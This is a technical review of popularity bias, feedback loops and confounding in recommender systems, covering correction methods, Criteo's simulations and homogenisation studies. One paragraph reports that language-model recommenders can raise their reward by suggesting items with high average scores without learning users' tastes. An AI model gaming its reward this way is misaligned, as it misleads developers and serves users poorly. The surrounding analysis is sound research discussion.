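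The amount of popularity in the learned vectors also varies. Cheng tested the idea on product views from Alibaba, using a simple model with one vector per user and one per item. The popularity component shared by all users made up only 1.9% of the variation in scores, after subtracting each user's average score. The cosine between the main item pattern and the logarithm of popularity was 0.53, well below the values reported by Lin and colleagues, who used raw counts and did not subtract the averages. Views in the Alibaba sample were also spread unusually evenly across items, with the top 1% of items getting only 5%.

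### Two repairs

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is called Directional Decomposition and Correction (DDC). It starts from a fully trained model, keeps all the item vectors fixed and learns just two numbers for each user:

$$p_u^{\text{final}} = p_u + \alpha_u\,e_{\text{pop}} + \beta_u\,e_{\text{pref},u}$$

The first direction, $e_{\text{pop}}$, is the popularity direction. The second, the user's preference direction, is the average vector of the items in the user's history that the trained model scores highest (the top 30% in the main experiments). To keep the roles of the two coefficients separate during this extra training, the score of a clicked item depends only on $\beta_u$ and the score of an unclicked item only on $\alpha_u$. Training tends to make $\alpha_u$ negative, which moves the user's vector away from popular items.

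Liu and colleagues tested DDC on five models with data from Amazon's bookshop, the review site Yelp and the shopping site Tmall. Accuracy, measured by how near the top of the list the first correct item appeared, improved by between 6% and 29%. On Tmall, the average popularity of the recommended items fell by between 21% and 47%.

The paper's own ablation suggests that the popularity correction contributed little to DDC's accuracy. With matrix factorisation on Tmall, DDC raised the accuracy measure from 0.0599 to 0.0677. Leaving the popularity term $\alpha_u e_{\text{pop}}$ out of the final user vector still gave 0.0672, whereas leaving out the preference term gave 0.0591, slightly worse than no correction. Over 90% of the gain thus came from moving each user's vector towards the average of the items they had already clicked.

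Liu and colleagues also report that the BPR loss on the training data fell by more than 95%, and take this as a sign that the new vectors represent true preferences better. But DDC builds the preference direction from the user's training clicks, so moving the user's vector along it raises the scores of the same items used to compute the loss. Longer user vectors can also reduce the loss without changing any ranking. The accuracy tests are more convincing, but they used ordinary logs, where past exposure affected the test clicks as well as the training clicks. They show that DDC predicts clicks better, but don't establish that it separates preference from exposure.

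Lin and colleagues' method, ReSN (Regulation with Spectral Norm), adds a penalty proportional to $s_1^2$ to the loss, which keeps the first layer, the popularity layer, weaker during training. Calculating $s_1$ exactly took 649 seconds per pass through the MovieLens data. They cut this to 0.18 seconds, about the same as ordinary training, by using each item's total score across all users to approximate the first layer's item numbers.

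ReSN was tested in three ways. The ordinary test used held-out interactions from the same log. The equalised test sampled interactions so that every item appeared about equally often. The random-exposure test used ratings of items that Yahoo's music service and an experimental coat shop had shown to users at random. The measure is NDCG, which is 1 when all the items a user liked are at the top of the list and lower when they are further down. The random-exposure figures cover the top 5 items and the others cover the top 20, so figures are comparable only within a row.

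| Data and test | Matrix factorisation | With ReSN |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, ordinary | 0.3572 | 0.3857 |
| MovieLens, equalised | 0.1490 | 0.1745 |
| Douban, ordinary | 0.0440 | 0.0456 |
| Douban, equalised | 0.0116 | 0.0186 |
| Globo, ordinary | 0.1709 | 0.1682 |
| Globo, equalised | 0.0028 | 0.0256 |
| Yahoo songs, random exposure | 0.6672 | 0.6792 |
| Coats, random exposure | 0.5551 | 0.5871 |

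ReSN's largest gains are in the equalised tests, but these tests favour any model that plays down popularity. Equalising removes popularity from the answers, so such a model will do better even where popularity reflected quality. The random-exposure results are stronger evidence about preference. In those tests, ReSN improved the score by 2% for songs and 6% for coats. On Globo's ordinary test, it did slightly worse than the uncorrected model, perhaps because popularity predicts well what people will read next on a news site.

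When Lin and colleagues increased the penalty, accuracy rose and then fell. They conclude that popularity carries useful information about an item's appeal, and that the aim should be to stop the model from exaggerating popularity rather than to remove it. But the right penalty strength depends on how much of the popularity came from exposure. Neither ReSN nor DDC uses records of what users saw, so both would treat the two versions of the niche-item example alike.

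### What graph-based models add

Graph-based models treat the log as a network in which each click links a user to an item. LightGCN, the model in which Liu and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.99, gives each user and item a starting vector and then updates these vectors several times. At each step, a user's new vector is a weighted sum of the vectors of the items they clicked, and an item's new vector is a weighted sum of the vectors of the users who clicked it. The final vector is the average of the starting vector and all the updated ones. The weight on each link is $1/\sqrt{d_u d_i}$, where $d_u$ and $d_i$ are the numbers of links that the user and the item have.

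The square root reduces the influence of popular items without cancelling it. Suppose all users have made the same number of clicks, and one item has 100 times as many clicks as another. The popular item's weight in each user's sum is a tenth as large, but it enters 100 times as many sums, so its total influence is ten times as great. The next step passes that influence to every other item those users clicked.

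*Causality-aware Graph Aggregation Weight Estimator for Popularity Debiasing in Top-K Recommendation* (Que, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network to show that the users who lose most are those whose only click was on a popular item. The item receives information from all users, but these users receive information only from the item, so two of them with quite different tastes will drift towards the same vector. The paper attributes the imbalance in the network to the feedback loop between recommendations and clicks, and proposes learning the weights on the links instead of fixing them by formula.

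In *Post-hoc Popularity Bias Correction in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering*, Islam, Zheleva and Wang (2026) instead correct a model after it has been trained. They first estimate how far popularity explains each click by taking the item's average similarity to all users and subtracting its similarity to the other items this user clicked, with an allowance for pairs of popular items. The result is high when an item is popular in general but doesn't fit the user's history. They use these estimates to calculate a separate popularity direction for each user and each item, remove the component along that direction from the starting vectors, and pass the corrected vectors through the network again.

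Islam and colleagues tested this on data with random or nearly complete exposure, measuring recall, the share of a user's liked items that appear in the top 20. The correction raised recall from 0.157 to 0.241 on the coat data and from 0.140 to 0.151 on the Yahoo songs. On KuaiRec, a set of short videos whose test data record a response from nearly every test user to every video, recall rose from 0.0055 to 0.0988. This eighteenfold increase is less impressive than it looks because the uncorrected model was no better than chance. Choosing 20 of the 3,327 test videos at random would give an expected recall of 0.006.

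How well propensity weighting performs depends on the test data. Liu and colleagues found that a standard form of it made recommendations much worse on all three of their ordinary logs. Islam and colleagues found that a version of it raised recall on the coat data to 0.230, close to the recall of their own method, but did worse than no correction on the Yahoo songs and KuaiRec.

### Sequence models

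Many current recommenders predict a user's next choice from the order of their earlier ones. An encoder, such as the recurrent network in GRU4Rec or the attention-based network in SASRec, turns the history into a vector, and the model takes the inner product of that vector with each item's vector. Cheng's formula applies to any encoder because the popularity term comes from the data and the softmax. A more advanced encoder can change how strongly popularity appears in the vectors, but it doesn't remove the cause. *Session-based Recommender Systems*, a 2025 analysis of models that predict from a single visit, finds that these models also favour items with longer vectors, as the inner product did with the hit.

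One remedy is to give the model the popularity term separately during training, so that the vectors don't have to encode it. In Cheng's test on the Alibaba data, this removed 98.6% of the shared popularity component from the vectors' scores, while the fit to held-out views became 0.55% worse. Cheng then added recent popularity back in when ranking, which raised NDCG for the top 50 from 0.187 to 0.214 but reduced the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's recommendations from 98% to 73%. An engineer can see and adjust this trade-off because the popularity term is now a separate number.

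*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Sequential Recommendations with Sparse Prior-Regularized Objective* (Pembek, Klenitskiy et al., 2026) applies the idea to GRU4Rec and SASRec. Its loss also gives a probability of exactly zero to items whose combined score for relevance and popularity is too low, so training can focus on distinguishing the correct item from popular alternatives the user might plausibly have chosen. The method drops the popularity term when ranking. Across five datasets, the method reduced popularity bias and maintained or improved accuracy.

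### Recommenders built on language models

Some recommenders use a language model to generate the next item as a short sequence of codes, each of which narrows the choice further. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (2026) points out that the usual ways of assigning codes ignore popularity, so codes that lead to popular items compete with codes that lead to obscure ones at each step. Small errors can compound across steps. For example, a model that overstates the popular option by half at each of three steps overstates the popular item by a factor of about 3.4. *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) measured an average amplification of 246% for the most popular group of codes, with a stronger effect in the later, more specific codes.

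Popularity can influence recommendations even without item vectors. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) studies a model that continually trains on a news service's logs and writes out the title of the article to recommend. A popular article's title appears many times in the training data, so the model can memorise it as a string of words, as it can any frequent phrase.

Language models also bring in popularity from outside the site. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) distinguishes models tuned on a site's logs, which may absorb the popularity in them, from models used unchanged, which still rely on associations with popularity from their original training text. Even perfectly correcting the site's logs would not fix the second problem. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation*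 (2025) found popularity bias in a benchmark that included Netflix data. But the paper on news cites work by Lichtenberg and colleagues in which a simple recommender built on a general-purpose language model showed less popularity bias than conventional methods on a film task.

Developers can also reintroduce the problem through the training reward. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) examines language models that are rewarded when a conventional recommender scores their suggestions highly. Part of that score is the item's average across all users, so a language model can increase its reward by suggesting items with high averages, without learning anything about the individual user. The paper cautions that this average is related to popularity but is not a click count.

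GPTRec penalizes recommendations of popular items in its reward. SPRec trains the model to prefer items from the log over its own suggestions, with the strongest correction for items it suggests too readily. These methods respond to how often users click an item or how readily a model suggests it, neither of which shows how many users saw the item and did not click it.

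## Criteo's click model: how a team confounds its own logs

A company that runs a recommender can record which items it showed, including those nobody clicked, and which facts about the user it based each choice on. In principle, it can therefore adjust for everything that influenced exposure. Merkov and colleagues, who work at the advertising company Criteo, argue that companies lose this advantage through ordinary engineering decisions. They simulate a team that adds a feature (a recorded fact about the user) to its click model, removes it a day later, and ends up with worse recommendations than it started with.

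### Six days of retraining

Each simulated user has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with five possible values each, and the recommender chooses one of ten items to show. The simulations use 400,000 samples. Every night, the team fits a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting probabilities, to that day's clicks. The next day, the recommender shows each user the item with the highest predicted click rate, except in a small fraction of cases where it picks at random. The model has to learn 50 click rates if it uses only $x_1$, one for each combination of a value and an item, and 250 if it uses both features.

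On Day 0 every choice is random. The team trains a model on $x_1$ alone, and the click rate rises on Day 1. That night the team adds $x_2$, and the rate rises again on Day 2. The team then decides that $x_2$ isn't worth the engineering effort and goes back to training on $x_1$ alone. The click rate falls on Day 3, recovers on Day 4 and holds on Day 5, although the team has changed nothing else.

A smaller example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that $x_1$ is the user's country, and consider the users from one country. The second feature records whether a user has recently looked at sports gear, and half of these users have. The site can show an ad for a supermarket, which 6% of each half click, or an ad for running shoes, which 9% of those who looked at sports gear and 1% of the others click. The site picks an ad at random 10% of the time and otherwise shows the preferred ad, which therefore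 gets 95% of the views.

| | Features in the model | Preferred ad | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | none (random choice) | none | 5.5% |
| Day 1 | $x_1$ | supermarket | 5.95% |
| Day 2 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | shoes for sports fans, supermarket for the rest | 7.3% |
| Day 3 | $x_1$ | shoes | 5.05% |
| Day 4 | $x_1$ | supermarket | 5.95% |

On Day 3 the site has a lower click rate than it did when it chose at random. The size of the drop depends on the assumed preferences, both in this example and in Criteo's simulation, so neither predicts how many clicks a real site would lose.

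### Why the same procedure stops working

The team wants to know how often users with a given $x_1$ would click if the site showed item $a$ to all of them. Merkov and colleagues use the adjustment formula for blocking a backdoor path:

$$P(c \mid do(a), x_1) = \sum_{x_2} P(c \mid a, x_1, x_2)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)$$

A model that leaves out $x_2$ instead learns the click rate among users who happened to see the item:

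$$P(c \mid a, x_1) = \sum_{x_2} P(c \mid a, x_1, x_2)\,P(x_2 \mid a, x_1)$$

Only the last factor differs. The first formula weights each value of $x_2$ by its share of all users with that $x_1$, and the second by its share of those who saw the item. On Days 0 and 1 the exposure policy ignored $x_2$, so the two shares were equal and the formulas gave the same result, even though $x_2$ affected clicks.

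On Day 2 the policy used $x_2$, and sports fans made up 95% of the people who saw the shoe ad. A model without $x_2$ therefore estimates the ad's click rate at 0.95 × 9% + 0.05 × 1% = 8.6%, although the rate for all users is 5%. The supermarket ad gets 6%, so the model picks the shoe ad for everyone.

The bad policy on Day 3 shows the shoe ad without regard to $x_2$, so that night's log gives the correct 5%. The data recover this quickly because the team trains only on the previous day. If it trained on the last 30 days and had used both features throughout, the shoe ad would keep ranking first for 18 days.

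### An A/B test with a shared log

Companies usually compare two versions of a recommender with an A/B test, which assigns users to the versions at random. In Criteo's second simulation, one arm of the test uses only $x_1$, the other uses both features, and both retrain on their combined log. The click rate of the $x_1$ arm stays down for as long as the test runs, because the other arm keeps adding records in which $x_2$ affected who saw what. When each arm trains on its own log, the problem goes away.

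The same thing happens in the ad example with two equal arms. Even after the $x_1$ arm has shown the shoe ad to nearly everyone for a day, the ad's click rate in the combined log is 6.2%, still above the supermarket ad's 6%. The $x_1$ arm therefore keeps showing it and stays at 5.05%, while the $x_2$ arm gets 7.3%. The measured gain from $x_2$ is 2.25 percentage points, but the true gain is 1.35. A company could pay for a feature because its own test lowered the results of the alternative.

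Shared logs distort tests in other ways too. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, examined a test in which a large recommender promoted recent content in some countries and not in others. Users in the untreated countries also watched more of the recent content, especially where their tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries, apparently because the ordinary algorithm had learned about new items from the treated countries' data. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that sharing data can make the worse algorithm win. An algorithm that never tries unfamiliar items does badly alone, but in a shared test it benefits from the other's exploration without having to explore itself. In Criteo's simulation the shared data does harm, so sharing a log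 can bias a test in either direction.

### Click models and sale models

Different teams often build different parts of a recommender. In Merkov and colleagues' main example, one model predicts whether a user will click an ad and another predicts whether a click will lead to a sale. The system multiplies the two probabilities and shows the ad with the highest product. The sale model learns only from clicks, so it has much less data, which gives its team a good statistical reason to use fewer features.

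But both models influence exposure, so each trains on a log that depends on features it may not have. Suppose only the sale model has users' incomes as a feature. Half the users are wealthy, and 4% of them click on an ad for a watch, against 1% of the rest. The sale model steers the ad towards wealthy users until they make up 90% of its viewers. The click model then estimates a click rate of 3.7%, although the average over all users is 2.5%. Features available only to the click model distort the sale model's estimates in the same way. Retraining doesn't remove this error, because both models continue to influence exposure.

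The sale model also has a selection problem. It trains on people who chose to click but has to make predictions for everyone who might see the ad, as *Large-scale Causal Approaches to Debiasing Post-click Conversion Rate Estimation with Multi-task Learning* (2019) points out.

Merkov and colleagues support their argument about separate models with a causal graph, but they did not simulate it. The nearest experiments are in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (2021), where Hron, Krauth and colleagues studied systems in which fast models with few features nominate candidates and a slower model with more features makes the final choice. They found that how well the individual models perform does not predict how well the system performs, and proved that separately trained nominators sometimes do no better than chance. But their nominators were also too simple to fit the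 data well, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of confounding.

### How common the practices are

Merkov and colleagues call these practices pervasive, but they describe that claim as informed speculation, based partly on the absence of papers about how companies avoid the problem. Reports from other companies support their account of the practices themselves. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the advertising company Dable, describes training both arms on a pooled log as standard.

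Teams also routinely remove features. In *FORTE*, Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026) retrained a Pinterest search model without groups of 32, 48 and 59 features. All three cuts looked harmless in offline tests, but a live test ruled out the largest, and Pinterest removed 48 features, 43% of the total. Confounding could explain the difference between the offline and live results, because the old features had shaped the log used for the offline tests. Arun and colleagues don't identify the cause, and the model may simply have needed some of the 59 features.

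Di, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading*, report that Meta has phased 275 features out of its ranking systems. Removing 50 important ones at once cut online performance by 0.83%, while phasing them out cut it by 0.37%. They attribute the damage to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the cases it scores in use. That is a more natural explanation here than confounding, since a running model suddenly received blanks in place of values. No company has published a live measurement of how much it loses to the kind of confounding in Criteo's simulation.

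### Remedies and what they cost

A team can safely add a feature to all its models at once. If it removes one from all of them, it can wait until the affected log drops out of the training data and accept fewer clicks in the meantime. It can also apply the adjustment formula by training the larger model, which includes $x_2$, and averaging its predictions over $x_2$. The recommender then needs only $x_1$ when it serves users, but the team still has to maintain $x_2$ for training, which is the work it wanted to avoid. Merkov and colleagues expect practitioners to find this unappealing.

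Meta's gradual method should also help, though Di and colleagues designed it for other reasons. It withholds a feature in a growing share of cases and logs the feature as blank in those cases. If the choice of cases is independent of the users, the recommendations made without $x_2$ provide unconfounded data on what works without it. If the share grows by 2 percentage points a day, withholding the feature in all cases takes 50 days.

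For A/B tests, Merkov and colleagues recommend separate logs. An equal split halves each arm's training data, and Brennan and colleagues warn that the loss may hurt one algorithm more than the other, which biases the comparison again. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) proposes training each arm on all the data, with each record weighted by the probability that it came from that arm. Suppose the $x_1$ arm in the ad example mostly shows the supermarket ad. For that arm, a sports fan's view of the shoe ad would count a tenth as much as anyone else's, which restores the correct estimate of 5%. The weights depend on $x_2$, so the team must still record it. Si tested the method only in simulations.

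Oh and colleagues filter the log instead. In one version, an arm keeps the other arm's record only if its own model would have chosen the same ad. They simulated one model with 20 of 100 features and another with 50. They then measured how far sharing a log shifted the second model's choices from those it would have learned by serving all users itself. Separate logs reduced the shift by a factor of 8.2, and the filter reduced it slightly further. But the second model had all the features the first one used, so a dropped feature didn't cause the shift. The filter wouldn't fix Criteo's problem, because $x_2$ would still have determined who saw the ads in the remaining records.

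Separate click and sale models could use the same features, but the sale model's estimates would be noisier. A less demanding option is a balancing score, which summarizes how the extra features affect exposure in a form that every model can use. Merkov and colleagues also suggest fitting one joint model with every feature, then training simpler policies on its predictions, with each policy using only its own inputs.

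### Does a platform know every confounder?

The paper's general claim is that a recommender need never have unobserved confounders, because it has access to everything that led to its past recommendations. This is sound for the recommendations themselves. A user's mood may affect whether they click, but it can affect what the site shows them only through data the site holds, so a model that includes all of that data blocks the path from mood to recommendation.

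However, people find much of what they see on a site without a recommendation. Someone who hears about a song from a friend may search for it and play it. The friend's tip caused both the exposure and the play, but the site has no record of the tip. A model trained on all plays will overestimate how similar users would respond if the site recommended the song. The site can limit training to the exposures it chose, if the log labels them, but it then loses the rest of its data.

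Advertising auctions raise a similar difficulty. Oh and colleagues explain that a bidder's log contains only the auctions it won, so rivals' bids help decide which users appear in it, and rivals may know things about those users that the bidder doesn't. Merkov and colleagues reply that the bidder can treat its bid as the action and measure the effect of bidding, whether or not the ad appeared. To do this, it needs to keep records of the auctions it lost.

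Even recorded causes can be hard to adjust for. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked whether a strong ad at the top of a Bing results page helps the ad below it. The second ad drew clicks on 7.5% of pages with a strong top ad and 6.2% of pages with a weak one. But when they split the pages by the second ad's predicted click rate, its actual click rate was lower under a strong top ad in both groups, at 4.8% against 5.1% where the predicted rate was low and 15.6% against 18.1% where it was high. The likely reason for the reversal is that people looking to buy something click on more ads of every kind. Bing had the search queries, but a query is only a clue to what the user intends, and Bottou and colleagues warn that further confounders could reverse the result again.

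A company can also hide data it has already logged. When Pinterest removes a feature, the last steps of its procedure are to hide the feature in existing datasets and then stop logging it. Nobody can then use those datasets to adjust for the feature's influence on older recommendations.

Public datasets rarely include the exposure policy or its inputs, so outside researchers usually have to work without them. Some try to infer the hidden causes from patterns in who watched what. Others estimate each item's propensity from how often it appears in the log. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) tests the second approach with two simulated items. One satisfies 70% of all users, while the other satisfies everyone in a minority and nobody else. The existing policy shows the niche item mostly to the minority, so that item almost always succeeds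 in the log, and the estimate wrongly makes it look like the better item to show everyone. The standard checks still pass, because they compare the propensities with the same log frequencies the researcher used to calculate them.

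## Simulated communities: what repeated retraining does to users

Criteo's simulated team lost clicks by changing the features in its model. A recommender that nobody changes can also go wrong, because each retraining adds records that its own recommendations helped produce. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) call this algorithmic confounding, which they say occurs when a platform models its users' behaviour without accounting for what it recommended to them. The confounder is taste, which affects both the recommendations and users' responses to them.

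If two users of a real site watch the same films, you can't tell from the log whether they share a taste or just saw the same list of recommendations. Chaney and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a community and setting its users' tastes themselves.

### A hundred users who always choose something

A user's taste and an item's attributes are each a list of 20 numbers that add up to 1. An item's value to a user, or utility, lies between 0 and 1 and is close to the inner product of the two lists. Under the simulation's settings, nearly every item belongs mainly to one of 20 types, and some types appeal to many more users than others.

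Utility has two parts, $V_{ui} = P_{ui} + Q_{ui}$. Users know $P$ before they choose, and on average it makes up 98% of the total. They don't know $Q$. From a ranked list, each user takes the item with the highest value of

$$\text{rank}^{-0.8} \times P_{ui}$$

The first factor represents people's tendency to click near the top. It is 1 for the first item and about 0.16 for the tenth, so the tenth item has to be worth more than six times as much as the first to score higher. For example, an item worth 0.8 in tenth place scores lower than one worth 0.15 at the top.

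At every step the site adds ten new items, and each of the 100 users picks one item they haven't had before. Four of the six recommenders learn from behaviour. One ranks items by popularity, one matches item attributes to a profile of the user (content filtering), one uses matrix factorisation, and one relies on the choices of the user's friends (social filtering). The other two are for comparison: a random recommender shuffles the items, and an "ideal" one ranks them by their true utility to the user. Chaney and colleagues ran the simulation with ten random seeds and averaged the results.

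They give the length of a run as 1,000 time intervals, but the two training schedules they describe each add up to 100. The figure of 100 is almost certainly right, and the 1,000 probably refers to items, since ten new items at each of 100 intervals makes 1,000. Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021) read the paper this way when they rebuilt the simulation in *T-RECS*.

Under single training, the site recommends new items in random order for 50 steps, trains the model once, and then uses it for another 50 steps. Under repeated training, the random period lasts only 10 steps, and the site retrains the model on all the data so far at each of the remaining 90 steps.

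### Overlap and concentration

Homogenisation here means that users' choices become more alike than their tastes warrant. The measure of likeness is the Jaccard index, the number of items that two users have both chosen divided by the number that at least one of them has chosen:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{|D_u \cap D_v|}{|D_u \cup D_v|}$$

By the end of a run, each user has chosen 100 of the 1,000 items. Two users who chose at random would share about 10 items, for an index of 10/190, or about 0.05. People with similar tastes should overlap more than that, so Chaney and colleagues subtract the index the same two users would have under the ideal recommender. They pair each user with the one whose learned vector is most similar by cosine.

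For concentration they use the Gini coefficient, as the Music Lab researchers did. If $n$ items are ranked from least to most chosen, $r_i$ is an item's rank and $c_i$ the number of users who chose it, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_i (2r_i - n - 1)\,c_i}{n\sum_i c_i}$$

Overlap and concentration can come apart, even with four users and four items:

| | Overlap with most similar user | Average overlap, all pairs | Gini |
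|---|---|---|---|
| Users 1 and 2 choose A and B; users 3 and 4 choose C and D | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| All four users choose A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

### Results of the two schedules

When the recommenders were trained only once, overlap between similar users rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back to it. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one raised overlap above the ideal level, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random, popularity ranking raised overlap the most, followed by matrix factorisation and social filtering, and content filtering raised it the least. Matrix factorisation and content filtering affected overlap between similar users about equally, but matrix factorisation concentrated choices on fewer items.

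The contrast between the schedules suggests that retraining causes the effect, but the schedules also differ in two other ways. The model that trains once learns from 5,000 choices made under random exposure, while the other starts with 1,000. The first model is also limited to recommending the 500 items that existed when it was trained, so users find later items only because the site mixes them into the lists at random. Either difference could affect overlap without any feedback loop.

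The evidence on utility is weaker than the paper's title implies. Users who lost more utility relative to the ideal recommender tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour, but this correlation does not establish that overlap caused the loss. A model that fits a user with unusual tastes badly may recommend the majority's favourites, which would both lower that user's utility and raise their overlap.

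### How much the assumptions matter

Users' tastes never change in this community, so although their behaviour can converge, the simulation can't show whether recommenders alter what people like.

The 98% figure matters less than it seems to. If every user knew exactly half of each item's utility, they would make the same choices as if they knew all of it, because halving every value leaves the order unchanged. Ignorance affects choices only if users know more about some items than others, and with the paper's settings the known share has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 percentage points. The users in effect know every item's utility, and they miss better items because they are drawn to the top of the list. A real recommender often helps by telling people about things they had never heard of, but users in this simulation could gain almost nothing that way.

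Every user also has to choose one item per step and cannot leave, so a bad list makes the choices worse without reducing their number. In Music Lab, by contrast, visitors downloaded fewer songs when the chart was inverted. Chaney and colleagues say that allowing different levels of activity would not change the results substantially. The ban on repeat choices suits films better than songs or groceries.

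The users don't see how many others have chosen an item, so there is no conformity. Popularity affects their choices only by changing what the site puts near the top, so the extra overlap is an effect of exposure alone.

### One line of code

Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt the simulation from the published description, without the original code, and ran it 400 times per recommender. They got qualitatively similar results using the original measure. But the description left some details open, such as whether a new item stays in a user's list after the site first mixes it in, so they tried many interpretations and kept the one that came closest to the original results. Their replication therefore shows that at least one interpretation of the paper reproduces its findings, but it isn't a fully independent confirmation.

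The same Princeton group reports a more troubling finding in *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021). They had at first misread how the original paper pairs users, and matched each user with the one whose true taste was most similar instead of the one most similar according to the model. The two versions differ by one line of code out of hundreds. When users were paired by true taste, matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenised them less than the ideal recommender did, which reverses the original conclusion for both.

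A four-user example shows how the choice of pairs can change measured homogenisation. Suppose users 1 and 2 have the same taste, and the ideal recommender gives each of them items A and B. It gives users 3 and 4 items C and D. A model wrongly groups user 1 with user 3 and user 2 with user 4, then gives A and C to each user in the first group and B and D to each user in the second. Pairing users by the model's vectors matches user 1 with user 3. Their overlap is 1 under the model and 0 under the ideal recommender, so homogenisation appears to rise by the maximum amount. Pairing by true taste matches user 1 with user 2, whose overlap is 0 under the model and 1 under the ideal recommender, so homogenisation appears to fall by the maximum amount. The average overlap across all six pairs is 0.33 under both the model and the ideal recommender.

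Pairing users by learned vectors tends to exaggerate homogenisation, because the model learns those vectors from the same choices whose overlap is then measured, whereas pairing them by true taste tends to understate it, because any error that separates two similar users counts as diversity. Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions of similarity reasonable. The original paper's random pairing has neither problem, so its finding that overlap increases across the whole community is more reliable than the results for similar users.

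The Jaccard index also doesn't measure how similar different items are to each other. Lucherini and colleagues extended the simulation with creators who adjust their new items towards whatever users chose last. Each creator's output became narrower over time under every recommender, including the random one. If two creators start making similar items, their loyal audiences end up with nearly identical items, but the index stays at zero.

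### Correcting for the loop

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) isolates the effect of feedback by comparing two copies of the same model, one trained on responses to its own recommendations and the other on responses to items chosen at random. Comparing a model with the ideal recommender would mix the effect of feedback with the model's other faults, such as too little data.

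They also propose a correction called causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL). In their causal graph, recommendations affect ratings, ratings affect the model's estimates of taste, and those estimates determine the next recommendations. All the feedback passes through the previous model's estimates, so adjusting for them closes the backdoor path. CAFL weights each record by the inverse of the probability that the model in use at the time would recommend that item to that user. The site sets these probabilities, so it doesn't have to guess them from popularity.

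Ordinary inverse weighting fails if the site never recommends an item to the same user twice, because the probability drops to zero after the first time. CAFL fills the gap by reusing the response recorded on that first occasion. If the site makes one recommendation per step, the weight of a record is

$$W = \frac{N}{N-s}\left[(t-s) + \frac{N-t}{N-s+1}\cdot\frac{1}{p}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of possible user-item pairs, $s$ is the step at which the recommendation took place, $t$ is the current step and $p$ is the probability of that recommendation. Take 10 possible pairs and a recommendation from step 2, seen from step 4. If the model had a 1 in 2 chance of making it, the record's weight is 4.2. If the chance was 1 in 18, the weight is 17.5. Had the site recommended at random throughout, every record would have a weight of 10 and the correction would change nothing.

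CAFL assumes that a recommendation does not affect responses to other recommendations at the same step, that a user's response to an item does not depend on when the site recommends it, and that the site has some chance of recommending every item to every user at some point. A site that always shows its highest-scoring items violates the third assumption. Visible play counts violate the second, so CAFL can correct for exposure but not for conformity.

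Krauth and colleagues tested predictions on randomly chosen user-item pairs in a benchmark with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, adapted from the Chaney simulation. CAFL reduced the mean squared error from 2.001 to 1.818. Weighting records by the inverse of item popularity, a common shortcut, reduced it only to 1.990.

Krauth and colleagues' results on homogenisation depended on the community. In one built from MovieLens ratings, feedback increased the average overlap between users' recommendations, and CAFL reduced it. In their version of the original 100-user community, CAFL and the copy trained on random data both produced more overlap than the copy trained on its own log, possibly because a model with better data is better at recognising the tastes that people share. They conclude that feedback sometimes reduces homogenisation, and that the type of model and the amount of data can matter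 more. They averaged over all pairs of users, so the choice of pairs can't explain the result. It is compatible with the earlier finding that models homogenise users more than ideal recommendations would, but it means the feedback loop may not be the cause of the excess.

### Shoppers on Amazon

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from real purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers. The items are 1,561 product categories, such as coffee and vitamins. After six months of real data, the simulation runs for 24 months, and the recommender retrains every month. For each purchase, the customer picks from a list of 20 recommendations with a probability called the adoption rate. Otherwise, they pick from their own list of bestsellers (40%), things they have bought before (40%) and unfamiliar items (20%).

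As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, individual shoppers spread their purchases more evenly. The average Gini coefficient within a shopper's purchases fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. Across all shoppers, though, most recommenders concentrated purchases on fewer items. LightGCN, the graph-based model, recommended only the 20 bestselling categories and raised the average overlap between shoppers by 110%. NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorisation and the most accurate model in the study, reduced overlap by up to 33%.

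A recommender can increase the variety each person consumes while reducing the variety across the group. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette et al., 2020) illustrates this with four users who each consume a different item: A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume A and B, each user consumes two items instead of one, but the group consumes only two instead of four.

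The individual measure reflects only how evenly a shopper divides their purchases among the categories they have already bought. Someone who buys five coffees and five packs of vitamins has a Gini of 0, the most diverse score possible, and so does someone who buys only coffee. If the first shopper also tries one box of tea, their Gini rises to 0.24, which counts as less diverse. A fall of 35% therefore means more even purchases, but not necessarily a wider range.

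The simulated shoppers also have no true tastes to compare their purchases with. When they choose alone, the formula for an item's appeal depends on its popularity, a bonus for rarity and random noise, so personal taste enters only through the list of past purchases. The simulation can therefore measure changes in what people buy, but not whether they are better off. The 100-user community was nearly the reverse, with true tastes and no conformity. Amazon was also already recommending products to the customers in the starting data, so those data are not free of recommendations.

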